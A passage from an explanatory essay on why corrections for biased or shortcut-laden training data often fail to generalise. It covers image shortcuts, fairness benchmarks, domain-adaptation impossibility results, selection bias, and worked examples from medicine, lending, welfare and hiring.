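| Background | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

At first, the fence helps the shape outweigh a misleading background. Removing the fence takes away this accidental help, so the background decides more cases with the same weight as before, and the model starts to fail on photographs it used to get right. Removing the background instead makes every total positive, even though the fence remains. In this model, a developer can stop removing shortcuts once the true signal outweighs all the remaining ones combined, and removing the strongest first is most efficient.

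Alavi turned this into a procedure that edits training images, for example by replacing the background, and retrains the model on the edited versions. On two standard benchmarks, the procedure beat methods that use group labels when it could choose from a library of edits specific to each benchmark. When AI also proposed and made the edits, the procedure beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with the library's exact edits. The library supplies much of the knowledge about each dataset that a general-purpose method is supposed to work without.

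Automatic editing may mistakenly change the animal as well as the background. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, one such mistake among 1,000 training cases reduced accuracy on the worst-performing group to zero. A standard penalty on large weights made the model less sensitive to these mistakes.

Corrections require some knowledge from outside the training data. Alavi cites a proof that two different causal explanations can produce identical training data but imply different stable features. The 1,800 clinic records posed the same problem because two different populations could produce them.

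### Fairness methods on 44 datasets

Methods for reducing group gaps are just as inconsistent. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) applied seven of them to 44 datasets, mostly about law, the economy, finance and education. Many datasets record more than one characteristic, such as race and sex, which gave 136 combinations of dataset and characteristic. The study ran each method, plus an uncorrected logistic regression for comparison, on five random splits of each combination, producing 5,440 models.

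No method was consistently best. Corrections often changed a score by no more than 0.01, and larger improvements in fairness often came with less accurate predictions. Three methods tended to rank well, but one of them sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and another, which trains against a second network much as DANN does, often improved fairness with a large loss of accuracy.

Simson and colleagues then trained models to predict, from a dataset's properties, how well each method would work on it. Across the seven methods, the most important property was how accurately a person's group could be predicted from the other columns. The difference in base rates between groups mattered a lot for some methods and very little for others. For the method with the second network, the proportions of yes-or-no and whole-number columns mattered more.

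This is a useful start, but a developer cannot yet use it to choose a method. The share of yes-or-no columns can help to predict success, but it may only indicate what kind of dataset it is rather than cause the success. Also, nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. A developer can still use the study's collections of deliberately varied datasets to find where a new method fails.

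### Larger and more varied training data

More varied data may help more than any special training method. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves argue that if some model can predict every case correctly in every source, ordinary training can find it, given data from enough sources. Recognising cows nearly meets this condition, but predicting who will repay a loan does not, because people with identical files behave differently. A shortcut can then improve predictions on the training data. Colored MNIST fails the condition by design, since a quarter of its labels are wrong.

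Experiments with images support the argument. Yang and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with networks pretrained on either of two larger and more varied collections. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the pretraining collection became larger and more varied. In text inference, pretraining had also improved results on new datasets, and by more than the corrections did.

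The size and variety of the data grew together in the image experiment, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Meng's analysis of surveys suggests that variety matters more, because adding records from the same biased source removes little of the error.

Good scores on new data can also mislead, because the new data may contain the same shortcuts, as with X-rays. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found that models could often recognise some classes, such as zebras and container ships, from only selected image frequencies (patterns of coarse or fine detail).

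Recent vision-language models have trained on far larger collections of photographs but still often count four legs on a three-legged dog. Three-legged dogs are rare in almost any such collection, so gathering more pictures in the same way would add few of them.

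## What the corrections have in common and where they differ

General-purpose corrections rarely beat ordinary training across many datasets, but some corrections designed for one system worked well on it. A likely reason is that each correction combines the data with an assumption about how those data were produced, which can be true for one dataset and false for another. The table compares the seven cases on this point.

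| Case | How the data arose | What the correction assumed | Outside knowledge behind it | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Asthmatics got intensive care, and Black patients got less care for the same illness | Experts can spot misleading curves; a label that includes health reflects need better than cost alone | Doctors' knowledge of treatment; clinical records | No reported test of an edited model elsewhere; the new label cut the excess illness by 84% in national data |
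| Search clicks | Users clicked partly because a result was near the top | Whether users examine a result depends only on its rank | Random swaps, or logs from several rankers | Won a live test on one site; most methods gained little on Baidu's data |
| Loans and bail | Lenders and judges let only some people through | Refused people resemble approved ones in some stated way | Credit bureau records; random assignment of cases to judges | At one lender, small gains at best, and two methods did much worse than no correction |
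| Welfare checks | Caseworkers chose whom to investigate | Nationality should be unrelated to the label | A fairness goal, plus re-checks by investigators | The gap almost vanished in testing and reversed in the live pilot |
| Chest X-rays | Hospitals differed in patients, scanners and labelling | Balancing or hiding age, sex and race removes the shortcut | Each patient's recorded group | Gaps closed in Boston, but often not elsewhere |
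| Questions about images and text | Paid workers wrote the questions and sentences | The clue in the wording will mislead in use | Knowledge of how workers wrote, or of how the test reversed the answers | High scores on one benchmark, mixed results on others |
| Hiring | Models learned from web text, then from post-training | An instruction, or an edit to the activations, isolates the bias | Matched résumés and invented scenarios | Instructions failed in realistic prompts; one edit held up, another failed when the template changed |

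Every correction in the table needed something missing from the training records. This was sometimes a measurement, as when a search engine swapped results at random, and sometimes a judgement, as when Amsterdam decided that nationality and the label should be unrelated. The new hospital label did well on national data, probably because unequal access to care lowers spending on Black patients in much of the United States, not just at one hospital.

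Seven cases are too few to prove a general rule, especially since nobody has established why the corrections fell short at Baidu or in Amsterdam. Mathematical results give firmer support, because they show that every method needs some assumption of this kind.

### The same data, two opposite answers

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) study the case of a developer who has labelled records from one place and wants to use a model in another, where the records are unlabelled. We can adapt one of their examples to medicine as follows.

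A blood test gives a result from 0 to 100, and patients at the original hospital are spread evenly over that range. Those below 70 or above 90 are ill, and those in between are healthy. The developer can use only rules that call everyone below a cut-off ill and everyone above it healthy. The best cut-off is 70, which is wrong for the 10% of patients above 90. At the new hospital, every patient has a result above 90. Importance weighting therefore ignores the original patients with lower results, moves the cut-off to 100 and correctly calls all the new patients ill.

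| Patients at the new hospital | Errors without weighting | Errors with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All ill | 100% | 0% |
| All healthy | 0% | 100% |

The developer has exactly the same data in both rows, so nothing in those data shows whether to use the weights.

If the new patients are healthy, a result above 90 means something different at the two hospitals, which breaks the covariate shift assumption. But assuming covariate shift doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the original hospital's machine reports only odd numbers, the new one's reports only even numbers, and every patient with an odd result is healthy. Patients with even results might all be ill or all be healthy. Covariate shift holds in both situations, because no result occurs at both hospitals and so none can change its meaning. Any rule's error rates in the two situations add up to 100%, so every method must be wrong at least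 half the time in one of them, even though the two hospitals' results would look almost identical on a graph.

In this example, overlap fails completely. Weighting does work when there is overlap and plenty of records at every value. But X-rays, résumés and long medical histories almost never repeat exactly, so a developer has to assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the number of records a method needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. Many of those records can be unlabelled records from the new place, which are usually cheaper to collect.

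Ben-David and colleagues also cite a guarantee from 2006:

error in the new place ≤ error in the old place + d + λ

Here d measures how much the inputs differ between the two places. It is the largest difference between the places in the share of cases that fall in a region where two available rules disagree. λ is the lowest error, added across both places, that a single available rule can have. In the blood-test example d is 0.9, because 100% of the new patients but 10% of the old ones have results above 90. The guarantee then allows an error of 100%, so it is no help.

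A developer can estimate d from unlabelled data, but calculating λ requires outcomes from the new place. Without those outcomes, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether one rule could work in both places. The 2010 paper proves that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either a small d or a small λ.

### When a biased sample can be repaired

Those theorems take the two populations as given, whereas Bareinboim and colleagues start from the process that selected cases into the data. Their condition for correcting the bias without outside data is that inclusion is independent of the outcome given the inputs. This condition can fail even if the outcome has no influence on who is included.

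Suppose half of the ill people in a region live near a hospital and half live far away, and half of each group is severely ill. Ill people go into hospital if they live nearby or are severely ill. Of the severe cases, 30% die, and all the mild cases survive. Two in three hospital patients are severe cases, so the death rate in hospital is 20%. A survey then reaches 90% of the people who live nearby and 10% of those who live far away. Neither illness nor death affects who enters the survey, yet the death rate among the hospital patients it reaches is 15.8%, because the hospital patients from far away are all severe cases and the survey misses most of them.

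The remedy is to record where patients live and look up the true mix in the hospital's own register. The survey gives correct death rates of 15% for nearby patients and 30% for distant ones. If the register shows that two-thirds of patients live nearby, the overall rate is

2/3 × 15% + 1/3 × 30% = 20%

An analyst would have to know that distance matters before thinking to collect data on it. Bareinboim and colleagues admit that requiring such knowledge is demanding, but argue that any method for recovering the truth relies on it, explicitly or implicitly. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) likewise argues that, in learning generally, even infinite training data cannot restore causal information lost in sampling, although knowledge of the particular task or dataset sometimes can.

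### Whether the label comes before or after the text

Many corrections try to make a model ignore something, such as a patient's age or a word in a sentence. One approach makes the distribution of predictions the same across groups. Another does this only among cases with the same true label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right choice depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs.

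In film reviews, the outcome causes the inputs, because a reviewer forms an opinion and then writes text to express it. Suppose a model should predict from the text whether the rating is positive, without relying on the film's genre. Romance fans are generous, so 70% of romance reviews are positive, compared with 30% of horror reviews. A good model uses only the opinion expressed in the text and is right 90% of the time for both genres.

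For votes on whether a product review is helpful, the direction is reversed, because people read the text before they vote. Suppose the model should ignore whether a review's tone is cheerful or gloomy. Half the reviews of each tone are detailed, and a good model predicts "helpful" for those. Tone has no effect on the votes, but book reviewers tend to be cheerful and book buyers vote "helpful" more readily. Detailed reviews are therefore rated helpful 90% of the time if they are cheerful and 50% if they are gloomy, while brief reviews are rated helpful 50% of the time if cheerful and 10% if gloomy.

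| | Film reviews: romance / horror | Product reviews: cheerful / gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all reviews that the good model predicts as positive or helpful | 66% / 34% | 50% / 50% |
| The same share among reviews that really are positive or helpful | 90% / 90% | 64% / 83% |

The good film model is equal only among reviews with the same true label, while the good product model is equal only overall. If a developer forced the film model to be equal overall, a romance review would need more praise than a horror review to get a positive prediction, so the correction would make the model use genre, which the developer wanted to prevent.

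The right constraint also depends on what created the link. In the product example, a common cause, books, created it. If the link had arisen because only some reviews entered the dataset, equality within the label would be the right constraint even though the text comes before the votes, as long as the tone adds no useful information of its own.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon clothing reviews by swapping positive and negative adjectives and measuring how much a model's predictions changed. In one task, the model predicted from the review whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, so the label came before the text. Forcing equality overall made this model more sensitive to the swaps than no correction did. In another task, the model predicted helpful votes, so the text came first. There, forcing equality overall gave the best results when the link between sentiment and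 votes changed. These results support the theory, but the researchers knew what kind of link each task had because they had set its strength themselves.

Another test used MultiNLI, a text inference dataset for which workers wrote sentences to fit a given label. As the theory predicts, equality within each label greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, while equality overall did not help. For SICK and JOCI, by contrast, people labeled sentence pairs that already existed. The constraint needed for the same task may therefore depend on whether the label or the text came first.

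The theory fits chest X-rays less well. A disease changes the image, which suggests hiding the patient's group only among people with the same diagnosis, as CDANN does. Yet DANN, which hides the group overall, had the smallest average fairness gap outside Boston. This doesn't refute the theory, because age also affects who gets the disease, and the theory doesn't fully cover that situation. The training labels also come from reports that radiologists wrote after looking at the images, so one could argue that the image affects the label. If the causal direction is debatable for such a well-studied dataset, developers will often find it hard to use it to choose a constraint.

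### Why no single constraint suits every dataset

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend this result to models that learn from several sources. They distinguish four ways in which an attribute that the model should ignore can relate to the label:

- The attribute is independent of the label, as when hospitals stain tissue slides differently. Either constraint is valid.
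- The label determines the attribute, as with the colours in Colored MNIST. Predictions should be equal within each label.
- The attribute and the label share a cause, as with the book reviews. Predictions should be equal overall.
- Selection links them, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films get that many. Predictions should be equal within each label.

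They prove that no single constraint of this kind is valid for all four, so any method that always applies the same constraint will fail on some dataset, however well its developer tunes it. This helps explain why general-purpose corrections rank so differently from one benchmark to another.

In one experiment, models had to recognise toys in photographs where the lighting was linked to the type of toy. Ordinary training reached 65.5% accuracy on photographs from a new source. Making predictions equal across lighting conditions overall raised this to 72.7%, and making them equal across lighting conditions within each label raised it to 79.7%. The sources also contained different toys, so the correct constraint was to make predictions equal within each label and source, which reached 85.4%.

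Getting the assumption right still seems to matter, even though the wrong constraints also beat ordinary training here. Kaur and colleagues chose the settings with data that resembled the test source, which developers seldom have, and accuracy fell below 40% when they made a wrong constraint too strong. Their method also used each picture's recorded lighting, information that the rival methods in the main comparison mostly lacked. Even with the right constraints, it scored only 54.1% on digits whose colour and rotation both changed, compared with 49.3% for the best rival and about 50% for guessing.

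Data can show whether an attribute is related to the label, but they can show why only in special cases, for example when the dataset records every relevant attribute and all of them are related to the label in the same way. Otherwise a person has to supply the reason. Kaur and colleagues argue that supplying it is easier than drawing a full diagram of causes, which is true for tissue stains but less so for welfare applications.

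### Four kinds of failure

Some corrections fail because their assumption was false from the start. At the online lender Monedo, labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter failed for this reason, and the bivariate probit probably did too. A fair sample from the same lender was enough to reveal both problems. The Baidu case may be another example, if Baidu's users read the page in ways the examination model leaves out.

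A correction can also work on new data from its original setting but fail when the population changes. Chest X-ray models are the clearest example, because moving one to another hospital can create a gap that did not exist when the correction was made. The hiring instructions failed in a similar way when the prompt changed, although the applicants stayed the same.

With VQA-CP, researchers fitted corrections to the test used to evaluate them. The corrected models lost accuracy even on held-out questions from the training data, so a changed population cannot explain the failure. More varied training data would not have fixed it, because the problem was the test and how researchers used it.

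Finally, removing one bias can create or enlarge another. On the same pre-pilot data, Amsterdam's weights narrowed the gap by nationality but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, so new applicants cannot explain the widening. The later reversal in the pilot is harder to classify because its cause is unknown. The hiring models' preference for Black and female candidates may be another example, if it came from earlier attempts to prevent discrimination.

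The hospital corrections do not belong to any of these groups, because no reported test has shown either of them to fail.

### Methods that transfer better than their results

A random trial replaces an assumption with a measurement. Any search engine can swap results at random, and any lender can approve a few applicants by lottery, but each has to run its own trial because the estimates describe only its own users or applicants.

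A trial also measures a treatment's effect only in the people who enter it. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) gives the example of a pneumonia drug trial that accepts 70% of severely ill patients and 30% of mildly ill ones. Suppose the two groups are equally common, and the drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones. The trial will show an average benefit of 15.5 points, but the average for all patients is 12.5. Random assignment makes the comparison within the trial fair, but it doesn't change the mix of patients. If researchers know how common severe illness is among all patients, they can reweight the result.

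Checking the label doesn't require a theory of who ends up in the data. A hospital, a lender or a welfare office can check whether people with equal scores are equally ill, risky or likely to have made an error, as long as it has a better measure of that outcome than the label. The same check is useful in different places, though the results may differ.

Local audits transfer in the same way, but many organisations still don't carry them out. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam discovered its reversed gap because it kept measuring during the pilot. The city also ran outsiders' tests and returned only totals, which Lighthouse Reports suggests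 other public bodies could copy, although the work was slow and required some trust. An audit also needs reliable outcomes, and one based only on approved borrowers would have given badly wrong results for Monedo's models.

### Limiting the error without removing it

When an organisation cannot run a trial or collect outcomes, it may still be able to calculate how bad the error could be. The range of default rates for refused loan applicants is a simple example. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published a more elaborate method for medical models, which gives an upper limit on a model's average loss in the whole population, even if the analyst has population data on only some of the characteristics that affect who enters the records.

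Suppose income and disability both affect who enters a hospital's records. A census shows how many people have each income, but not how many people at each income level are disabled. The limit is the average, over the hospital's records, of

w × φ × loss

The weight w is ordinary importance weighting for income. The factor φ is a worst-case correction for disability. For each kind of case, φ is the frequency of that kind in the disability status where it is most common, divided by its frequency among all records at the same income level.

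Consider one income level where 20% of the recorded patients are disabled. The model has a loss of 1.0 on hard cases and 0.2 on easy ones. Hard cases make up 50% of the disabled patients and 10% of the others, so the average loss in the records is 0.34. In the population, hard cases at this income level cannot exceed 50% and easy ones cannot exceed 90%, whatever the share of disabled people. The limit is therefore

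0.5 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68

The true loss could be at most 0.60, and only if everyone at this income level were disabled. This limit is a little too cautious because it combines the largest possible number of hard cases with the largest possible number of easy cases.

In tests with simulated selection from the All of Us health data, the method gave a valid limit in 97% of trials, compared with 82% for the next best approach. The limit was usually close enough to be useful, exceeding the true loss by an average of 0.06. On fully synthetic data it was valid in 90% of trials, and none of the alternatives was valid in more than 50%. Liu and colleagues also trained models on records from a Boston hospital and treated All of Us as the wider population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where they could check the limit against the true loss, the two were close.

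The limit assumes that the hospital's records include every characteristic that drives selection, that the analyst has the population mean and variance of each, and that overlap holds. The simulations mostly met these conditions by design, and the limit became less reliable with small samples or strong selection. Liu and colleagues provide checks for such problems, but a characteristic that nobody recorded could still make the limit too low.

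Liu and colleagues motivate their work with a sepsis model that the records company Epic trained on data from three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the United States then used it, and critics found that it generalised poorly. A high limit would give a hospital reason to delay such a model and collect more representative data. A low limit would be less reassuring about fairness, because the method limits the average loss across all patients, and the loss for a small group could be much higher. Liu and colleagues leave limits for separate groups to future work, along with more complex models and data such as long medical histories.
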